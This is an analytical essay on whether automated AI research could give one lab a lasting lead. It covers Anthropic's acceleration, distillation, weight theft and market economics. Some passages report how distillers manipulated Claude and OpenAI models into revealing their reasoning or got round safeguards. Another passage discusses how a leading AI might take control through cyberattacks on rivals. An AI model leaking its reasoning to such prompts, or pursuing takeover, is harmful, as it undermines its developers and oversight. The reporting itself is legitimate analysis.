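Most of the public evidence on automated AI research comes from Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as a system's ability to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". By then, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025.

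Code is only an input to research. In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work counted as led by Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Anthropic also said that month that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for runaway progress.

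Two months later the evidence looked stronger. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data, and a small team did so for 11 weeks, until the end of October. The team saw test scores for three unreleased Anthropic models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change.

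METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. As a simple estimate, 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure gives a pace of about 1.7 times the old one from AI alone. Both numbers are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

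Including the unreleased models changed the estimate. An earlier Anthropic figure that left them out was 1.7 times. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but even if the employees were right, the whole company would not move 12 times as fast. If AI did half of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the total speed-up would be

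1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

Even infinitely fast AI could not raise this above 2. Further acceleration would require AI to take over some of the other half, which might include choosing research directions or waiting for experiments. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

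Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July already had. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but spoke for herself, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

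Anthropic changed its position in stages. On 2 November, in an update to its IPO prospectus, it warned that it might soon meet the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the passage at length. In it, Anthropic admitted that it had been slow to notice large increases in its research speed in the past and might be again. If the leader itself could miss the start of a runaway lead, rivals or regulators would find it hard to notice in time.

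On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company added that it had not based the decision on what it had seen from current models. The two statements can both be true, and neither means that Claude can build its successor alone. At the end of the month, Amodei wrote that today's AI still cannot do that.

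Anthropic might have wanted investors to think its products were about to improve themselves, but it also had a legal reason to report the acceleration, since a company can be sued if its prospectus hides a serious risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as making this self-improvement loop the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. If he is right, Anthropic expects those rivals to be close behind or ahead.

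### Several loops at once

A doubling of Anthropic's pace would point towards a single winner only if other labs had sped up less. METR's report covers Anthropic alone, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration falls from about 1.9 to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. This may mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors. It may also mean that Anthropic was slow before and that some of its acceleration was catching up.

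Public scores fit the second explanation at least as well. OpenAI led the ECI from December 2025 until June 2026, so Anthropic was behind for much of its year of doubled progress. By November both companies were above Epoch AI's trend line. Unless changes to the index explain this, both have sped up, and Anthropic is only tied with OpenAI after a year of faster progress.

Other labs describe similar loops. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. In September Google's Logan Kilpatrick said his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. Neither company has published anything as detailed as METR's report on Anthropic, so their loops could be much weaker than Anthropic's or already stronger. Still, it would be surprising if only one of three labs with similar models had learned to use them for research.

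Anthropic's redactions to the METR report suggest that it thinks its methods would help other labs too. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others a roadmap for going faster.

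The effect of this secrecy on a lead depends on whether the methods stay secret. In the terms of Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky, methods that others can readily use make it harder for one lab to pull far ahead, because they may spread through departing staff or independent discovery. But a lab that keeps them secret gets more of its progress from its own work, and its rivals no longer get the push that Kokotajlo compares to wind. McCandlish's decision was reasonable on safety grounds, and it would also have been right for a company trying to preserve a lead.

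Labs can also slow the loop on purpose. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before letting that model work on future models, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation had to wait that long before helping to build the next, the loop could run at most four to six times a year, even if training took no time. Labs that were three months apart would stay three months apart, but the gap in capability would have less chance to grow. If only the leader waited 90 days, it could lose a three-month lead in a single generation.

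## How lagging developers catch up

A lab that is behind doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its model's answers or wait for the same capability to get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that such shortcuts narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. Catching up is hardest for a follower with far less computing power, and many Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the leader's. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined.

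Developers do tend to catch up where they are weakest. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tests why with a regression of this form:

new model's skill = ρ × old model's skill + δ × best rival's skill + fixed effects

The fixed effects allow for differences between developers, skills and quarters. If followers mainly copied their rivals, δ should be above zero, because a stronger rival would give them more to copy. The study finds no evidence that δ is above zero. One possible explanation is diminishing returns, because the first improvements in a weak skill are the easiest, but the data are not enough to establish the cause.

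### Ideas and the people who carry them

Lagging developers can learn from published research that something can be done and roughly how to do it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has succeeded, the others know that the effort can pay off.

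Staff who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. In January 2026 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka argued that no company would have exclusive technology that year, mainly because researchers often move between labs. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, his fellow guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for State of AI in 2026*), agreed that ideas flow freely but thought that human effort and a lab's culture were harder to copy. He gave Anthropic's early bet on coding as an example.

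Public scores have fit Raschka's forecast, with OpenAI and Anthropic level on the ECI in November. But his claim was about ideas, and he expected budgets and hardware to set the labs apart. A lab could pull ahead with widely known methods if it were the only one that could afford to use them.

Ideas and people also flow towards the leaders. Moonshot AI's Kimi models use DeepSeek's published architecture, and the big American labs can read the same papers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays $100,000 to $200,000, so the richer labs probably attract more talent than they lose. A leader can slow the spread of its ideas by publishing less, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. A follower that learned exactly how a model was built on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months, while the leader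 kept advancing.

### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, transfers skills more directly. A follower sends the leader's model a large set of tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to predict them. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

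The most valuable material to train on is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model that solved 0.8% of the school-level problems in the GSM8K test. Training on questions and answers raised its score to 3.4%, while training on the reasoning of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised it to 52–55%. The benefit was much smaller on MATH, a harder test, where the model scored 11% after training on answers alone and 12–16% after training on reasoning.

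Labs therefore hide the full reasoning, and followers try to extract it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), people linked to Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning first. The scale of such campaigns has grown quickly. The table gives Anthropic's counts, with the February figures as quoted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

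| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 0.15 million |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |

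Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. If the counts are right, the exchanges contain a large amount of text. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. He and his colleagues had used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training their open model, Olmo 3. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

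It is much harder to say how much this text helps a follower catch up. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says distillation can deliver powerful capabilities in a fraction of the usual time and at a fraction of the cost. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), goes further and calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten.

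Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation is becoming less important. Distilled text is most useful near the start of the later training stages, when a model is entering a new field. After that, much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and the follower has to pay for those attempts itself. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher, and some research teams have had better results with a smaller one.

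The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced on 16 July 2026. Lambert thinks this probably had no effect, because Fable 5 came out only 37 days before the announcement. The agencies may have seen evidence that he hasn't, but their advisory is unreliable on dates. It lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled by the middle of that year. Another possibility is that Moonshot collected a lot of data from Fable 5, but too late to make much difference to Kimi K3.

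Labs can make distillation much harder. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. But CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round the defences.

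If one lab restricts access to its models, distillers may switch to another lab's. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information that both companies turned to OpenAI's Astra after Anthropic tightened access. They allegedly used Astra to train models including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. If the last four digits are a date, the model appeared about six weeks after Astra's launch. The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs or training data to confirm it.

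### Models anyone can download

An open-weight release gives followers an entire model at once. They can run it, study it, train it further or use it as a teacher. The best of these models are strong: Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index a day after its announcement, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Developers may also gain skills from closed models through open weights. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Chinese labs allegedly extract skills from American models without permission and publish the results as open weights. Western labs can lawfully build on those weights, but they are not allowed to train competing models directly on answers from GPT or Claude. Interconnects estimates that American open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by eight to nine months and Chinese ones by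 four to six. Chinese labs' alleged use of closed models could partly explain the difference, but the American open-weight developers may also have had less money or fewer people.

Downloading a model can bring a lab level with the best open developer, but no further. Running the largest models also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Developers can also stop publishing their models. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and Meta, once the best-known champion of open models, has wavered. Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep publishing for a few years and then to consolidate, because the research is expensive and there is no clear way to make money from open models.

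### Shared suppliers and falling costs

Most labs buy or rent Nvidia's chips, so a better chip helps the leader's rivals too. Google is the main exception, since it designs its own and avoids paying Nvidia's large profit margin. American export controls are meant to deny Chinese labs the best chips, though some labs smuggle them or rent them through cloud companies. Chinese labs can also use Chinese chips. Gul notes that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on them. Epoch AI still thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years.

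Meanwhile, better methods reduce the computing power needed for any given capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a speculative guess. For a follower that can afford less than the leader, the wait is roughly

delay in years = ln(computing gap) ÷ ln(f × g)

where f is how many times the requirement falls each year and g is how many times the follower's budget grows. Suppose that both are three. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then match the leader's present model after about a year (ln 10 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 1.05). If distillation also cut its requirement fourfold, the effective gap would be 2.5 and the wait about five months.

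The inputs to this calculation are invented, and it covers only the falling cost of matching the leader's present capability. By the time the follower reaches that capability, the leader will have moved on to a more expensive one. Few companies can pay for training at the frontier, and falling costs alone will not increase that number if the largest budgets keep growing faster than costs fall.

### Stolen weights

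A lagging developer could obtain an unreleased model through theft. Copying a 2.8-terabyte model at a gigabit per second would take a little over six hours, unless the lab noticed or limited how fast data could leave its network. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, which keeps China in the race.

There is much less public evidence of stolen weights than of distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the people behind the campaign, which began in July 2026, manipulated the model into revealing its reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database. Stolen weights would be worth more than a model's answers, but the thief would still need enough chips to run the model and train a successor. Methods are easier to take, since a researcher may only need to remember them.

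### Building the next model with the leader's own

Parker Whitfill has challenged the argument that self-improving AI would lock in a lead, on the grounds that a follower could copy the leader's model. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower that gets hold of GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. The follower would then be ahead, having spent far less on research.

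Chinese companies have already used American models in their development work. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and advance its research on model architecture. The American agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse its internal software. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that distillation can also give a follower a better starting point for its next model.

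Whitfill's argument works only if the follower can use the leader's latest model. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, but they would do little to stop someone with a false identity. Technical defences against copying a model's reasoning might not help much either, because a request for help with training code looks like ordinary programming. A leader could protect itself by releasing a weaker model or limiting outsiders' use of its best one.

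The follower also needs enough computing power. If it buys access to GPT-8, the model runs on OpenAI's chips, which partly offsets a shortage. But the follower must still run experiments and train GPT-9 on its own chips, and experiments use most of a lab's computing power. A leader with ten times as many chips can test far more of the ideas GPT-8 generates.

Finally, the follower must be quick. If it starts as soon as the leader releases a model, it will finish the next one behind by

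lag = release delay + follower's building time − leader's building time

Suppose OpenAI releases GPT-8 two months after finishing it and uses it to build GPT-9 in four months. A follower that starts using GPT-8 at release and takes five months to match GPT-9 will do so three months after OpenAI finishes it. That lag would be the same whether the follower had previously been six months or two years behind, so an old lead doesn't keep growing if followers have regular access to the latest model.

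But the follower doesn't overtake the leader in this example, because OpenAI could use GPT-8 first. If both build equally fast, the follower stays behind by exactly the release delay. To get ahead, it would have to make up more than that delay by building faster, or OpenAI would have to have a setback. If research sped up, the same delay would leave the follower further behind in capability.

### One powerful AI or many

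In a January 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge leans weakly towards expecting a future with many AIs of roughly equal power, rather than one AI that controls everything. He argues that an AI could take control through self-improvement only if the time it needs to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over its closest rival. Because training runs take three to six months, he doubts that the leader of a close race could improve that quickly, though an AI that could learn new skills without a full training run might go faster.

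He adds that the leader would have to turn intelligence into power just as quickly. Winning elections or buying up all the computing power would probably take longer than a few months. A cyberattack on rival labs could be fast enough, so the outcome depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence. Defences against a hostile AI would also protect rivals from the leader's well-behaved AI, so some safety measures make a single winner less likely.

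If the first AI fails to take control early, Millidge expects the other AIs to join forces against it, as players do in strategy games when one empire grows too large. An AI with 40% of the world's computing power could beat rivals with 25%, 20% and 15% one at a time, but together they have 60%. They would have to recognise the threat and agree to act before the leader outgrew all of them. Millidge accepts that extremely fast growth could prevent this.

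He also notes that the one-winner view was common when OpenAI was years ahead, and that the many-AI view spread as other labs drew level. Today's close race doesn't show which view is right, because people who expect a single winner would also expect companies to compete this hard to win.

### If the best models stayed in-house

If the leading labs stopped releasing their best models, followers could no longer distil them or use them for research, but they could still learn from older models. When Z.ai found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards were spoiling its attempts to copy the model's cyber skills, it switched to an older Claude model and a model from another lab. With the invented figures used earlier, losing distillation altogether would lengthen a poor follower's wait from five months to about a year.

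Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even a permanent end to distillation would set back the labs that rely on it only temporarily. Independent labs would suffer most because large technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's video. Existing open-weight models would stay available, but new ones might improve more slowly if their developers had depended on distillation.

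If the leading lab kept its best model private, its staff would still change jobs, and their knowledge would be worth more to rivals. Rivals would still make some of the same discoveries independently, but without a new model to test, they would have less idea of what was possible. Anyone with enough money could still buy chips, unless export controls barred them. Theft would become more tempting, since it might be the only way to get the model itself.

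Most of these surviving channels favour companies that can afford good researchers and large data centres. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore probably stay close to one another without seeing each other's best models, while smaller developers fell further behind. Withholding the best models would be more likely to leave a few leaders than one. A single lab might still pull far ahead if its hidden model sped up research enough and its rivals had nothing similar.

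Keeping a model in-house is also expensive, because the lab gives up sales that could pay for the next one. Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic to keep distillers out. In February Lambert predicted that no leading lab would risk ending general API access to its models. A lab that did so alone would lose customers to its competitors. Holding each model back for a few months would cost less, and each month of delay would put any follower that depended on that model another month behind.

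## Whether a technical lead becomes lasting dominance

To dominate an economy, a lab with the best AI would have to sell what its AI can do, spend the money on extending its lead, and keep doing both faster than rivals can catch up. Forecasters on Metaculus give about a 5% chance that one AI company will dominate the world economy five years after AGI, so most of them must expect at least one of these steps to fail. To override its rivals altogether, a lab would also have to withstand governments, which would take more than money.

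### A lead that feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by RAND in February 2026, the economist Tobias Sytsma models this process mathematically, using two economies rather than two companies. He tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in how capable their AI is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

Better AI is useful for more jobs, so a lead in capability produces a lead in deployment. Wider use generates data and experience, which improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise the leader's income, and the leader can spend some of it on chips and data centres, which allow still more deployment. Meanwhile the follower copies the leader's methods, finds its own uses for AI and builds its own data centres. The leads in capability, deployment and data centres therefore each shrink by some percentage a year unless something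 renews them.

If hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the loop:

yearly change in capability lead = learning × deployment lead − fading × capability lead

yearly change in deployment lead = uptake × capability lead − fading × deployment lead

Learning is how much use improves the AI, and uptake is how much better AI increases use. The two kinds of lead can fade at different rates. If neither lead can grow without the other, the loop feeds itself when

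learning × uptake > capability fading × deployment fading

Suppose both leads start at 10 points and fade by 20% a year. If learning and uptake are both 0.1, each lead loses two points in the first year and regains one, so it is multiplied by 0.9. If both are 0.3, each lead loses two points and gains three, so it is multiplied by 1.1.

| Yearly factor | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
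|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 16.1 | 25.9 | 67.3 |

A larger head start would raise every number in the table, but the first lead would still fade and the second would still grow.

The loop can take two other forms. In one, the runaway loop of automated research, the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement, so its capability lead grows instead of fading, however weak learning and uptake are.

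The other form involves a shortage of hardware. At first a shortage helps the follower, because the leader cannot deploy more AI than its chips can run. But the leader's higher income may let it build data centres faster, and then the shortage holds back the follower more. RAND finds that this loop feeds itself when

learning × reinvestment > capability fading × (hardware fading − reinvestment)

Reinvestment is how much extra income speeds up the growth of the hardware lead. With both fading rates at 0.2 and reinvestment at 0.05, learning would have to exceed 0.6 for the loop to reinforce itself. If reinvestment doubles to 0.1, learning has to exceed only 0.2. A leader that puts much of its income into chips can therefore stay ahead even if it learns fairly little from its customers. Slow financing delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't stop a loop that already reinforces itself.

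### 4,000 simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so RAND drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 races, each lasting 20 years. The lead faded in about 21% of the races, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about 51%.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges assumed. They are not the odds of dominance, and RAND does not present them as a forecast. The capability lead could change by anything from −30% to +50% a year, with every value equally likely, so five-eighths of the draws assumed self-improving AI from the start. Of the 2,024 races that ended in a hundredfold gap, 1,942 were among those draws.

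That leaves roughly 1,500 races without self-improving AI. The lead faded in more than half of these, and only 82, or about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap. Across all races where the lead was growing but fell short of a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. So in this model, overwhelming dominance within two decades mostly requires AI that improves itself.

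Self-improving AI also makes a runaway lead harder to stop. RAND tested a package of measures that the follower uses to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once the leader is five times as rich. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6.2% of cases with it.

A lab's lead should fade much faster than a country's, because its staff can join a nearby competitor and its rivals buy chips from the same suppliers and sell to the same customers. At the fastest rate of fading RAND considered, a capability lead halves in a little over two years, whereas a model has typically held first place on the ECI for about seven weeks. If half of a lab's capability lead faded every two months (a rate of about 4.2 a year) and its deployment lead still faded at 0.2, learning × uptake would have to exceed 0.83 for the lead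 to last. The highest value in RAND's simulations is 1, so the lab would need nearly the strongest feedback that RAND considered. Even that might not be enough if its customers also switched quickly.

RAND's model also simplifies in ways that matter for labs. It has no third competitor who could overtake both sides, and it assumes that AGI can completely replace human workers and that its owners can control it.

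### Why the market may have room for only a few labs

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before the first customer pays anything, while answering one more question costs little. A lab with more customers can spread the cost of training over more sales. The number of labs that a market can support is at most

number of labs = customers' total payments above running costs ÷ one lab's yearly cost of staying at the frontier

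*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) raises the possibility of a natural monopoly in frontier AI, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. To illustrate with invented figures, if customers pay $60 billion a year above running costs and staying at the frontier costs each lab $10 billion, there is room for six labs. If staying at the frontier costs $30 billion, there is room for two, and at $40 billion only one could survive. According to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of the study, the cost of computing and the need for vast amounts of data may leave the market for the most advanced models extremely concentrated.

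Computing contracts can also keep rivals out, because chips that one lab has reserved are not available to another. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reported that the company's draft prospectus listed $518 billion of obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure in the coming years. By late November, Parekh put Anthropic's computing commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion.

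But a lab that loses its lead still has to pay for its contracts. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, notes that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its $518 billion in contracts. If payments were spread evenly over five years, a schedule assumed here for illustration, they would come to about $104 billion a year, nearly twice the $53 billion in revenue that Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic to make in 2026. So although the contracts help a lab while it keeps growing, they could ruin it if growth stops.

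Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic while developing Gemini, so some of Anthropic's spending goes to a competitor. According to Economic Policy's summary, Korinek and Vipra expect AI firms to have growing reasons to combine with suppliers of chips and data, and with makers of consumer products. A supplier that also trains models can give its own lab the first choice of chips, or earn money from whichever lab wins. If Anthropic came to dominate AI sales while depending on Google's hardware, Google might collect much of the profit.

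Customers can also strengthen a leader by using its product. A coding agent's users reveal which solutions work in real projects, and the lab can train on that data if its terms allow. The agent may also become harder to replace once it has access to a company's files and information about how its staff work. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, told Mint that good products and sales teams could matter even more than the best models. If he is right, the dominant firm may not be the one with the technical lead.

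### Why customers may not stay

Even when there are only a few labs, price competition can keep their profits low. Suppose two labs sell equally good AI that costs each of them $1 a task to run. If one charges $2, the other can charge $1.90 and take its customers. They can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $1, which leaves almost nothing to pay for training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the AI market was close to it.

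Their own study shows how quickly the market changed. Its first draft, in September 2023, described GPT-4 as having a significant technological lead and OpenAI as having most of the market. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. The best models from OpenAI and Google were so closely matched that voters on the ranking now called Arena would have preferred OpenAI's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Meta was giving its models away, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs.

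New competitors could still enter. Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. xAI's rise is weaker evidence for this now, because entry costs more and xAI has since dropped back.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, doubts that AI companies can repeat the success of the internet giants. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he points out that people joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas one person can use Claude while another uses ChatGPT. Switching between them has so far been fairly easy. Yet he thinks the companies' valuations and spending are consistent with competition for a "winner-take-most" market.

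Furman compares better models to faster cars. Racing drivers care whether a car can reach 500 miles an hour, but most people would be content with 100. Likewise, the best model may matter to fewer customers as cheaper ones become good enough. In RAND's terms, this would weaken uptake, because a better model would no longer attract many more users.

Some of Anthropic's customers are already switching to cheaper models. Mint reports that many of the heaviest users of AI agents, who are nearly always software engineers, have begun to do so. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could stop spending.

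Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system may fail against the best. AI research could be another exception, since a slightly better research system might speed up development of the next one. These may be small markets, but they include the work that matters most for a runaway lead, so a lab could lose most ordinary customers to cheap models and still be far ahead in the uses that give it power.

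Korinek and Vipra argue that if AGI could do any cognitive work, and with suitable hardware any other work that people let it do, the market for AI models would be the entire economy. A monopoly in that market would bring far more power than one in search or social networking. But competition could still push down the price of AI work, and then most of the gains would go to its users.

### How the revenue lead changed hands

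OpenAI's nearly threefold lead in revenue over Anthropic did not last. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to just under $4.6 billion, and Goldman's forecast of $53 billion for 2026 is about 50% more than the $35 billion that OpenAI expected.

The cloud partners' share of sales, which only Anthropic counts as revenue, is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For Anthropic's revenue to fall to OpenAI's level, the partners would have to keep

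1 − 35/53 ≈ 34%

of everything Anthropic sells, including what it sells directly.

Later figures make Goldman's forecast look attainable. The public version of the prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). These figures are probably for the first half of 2026, since Pejic puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, against OpenAI's $10 billion. If so, Anthropic needs $19.7 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $53 billion, about 16% more than in the third. Pejic says both companies have been growing by roughly 50% a quarter.

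Anthropic's losses are harder to interpret. It reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, but about $34 billion of this was an accounting charge for the increased value of financing that could convert into Anthropic shares. Its operating loss was a little over $8 billion, and computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Pejic says OpenAI's operating losses in the most recent quarter were 24 times as large as Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable.

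RAND's equations cannot produce this reversal, because every advantage in the model leads to more advantage, so a follower can draw level but never overtake. When coding agents became the main source of revenue, OpenAI had spread its research across images, voice and other skills, while Anthropic had concentrated on writing code and working with other software. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users did not give OpenAI enough of an advantage in selling to programmers.

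Anthropic's lead may not last either. OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled from the second quarter to the third, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic. In late November, Parekh put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and said OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion, a much smaller gap than in the third quarter. Anthropic's models were still better at very long tasks. On MirrorCode, which tests them on such tasks, Anthropic's best model from July outperformed the leading model OpenAI released months later.

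Pejic expects money to decide the contest, so he sees a two-way race that excludes OpenAI. Anthropic's listing and a private share sale raised $107 billion, and he thinks OpenAI will struggle to do the same. He argues that if OpenAI listed its shares now, investors would probably value it well below its last private target of $1.25 trillion because it loses much more money than Anthropic.

Pejic's argument relies on the claim that cash "often translates linearly to model quality" at the frontier. But in August 2026 Google was about five months behind on the ECI, although it had its own chips and a hugely profitable search business, and OpenAI was level with Anthropic in late November despite its losses. So far, money has not been enough to put a lab in front. A shortage of money takes time to affect models, however, so Pejic may yet be right about OpenAI.

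Investors are not clearly betting on one winner. Anthropic floated at $1.5 trillion, below the expected $2 trillion. A week later its traded shares were worth about $1.2 trillion, roughly the same as OpenAI's private valuation. By 1 December the share price had risen by about a third. Two valuations of $1.25 trillion could mean that investors expect both labs to prosper. They could also mean that each lab has an even chance of a prize worth $2.5 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing:

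½ × $2.5 trillion + ½ × $0 = $1.25 trillion

Like the first-to-AGI shares, the valuations cannot distinguish a photo finish from a runaway winner whose name nobody knows yet.

The revenue forecasts are more informative, since they describe two large companies. Goldman projects that Anthropic's revenue will be $636 billion in 2030, while William Blair, another bank, projects $414 billion. OpenAI has told investors that it is aiming for $446 billion that year. Even Goldman's figure is only about 0.6% of the $100 trillion that Korinek and Vipra give for the world economy in 2023, so a lab could be the most valuable company in history without coming close to dominating the world economy.

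### When a lead gives power over rivals

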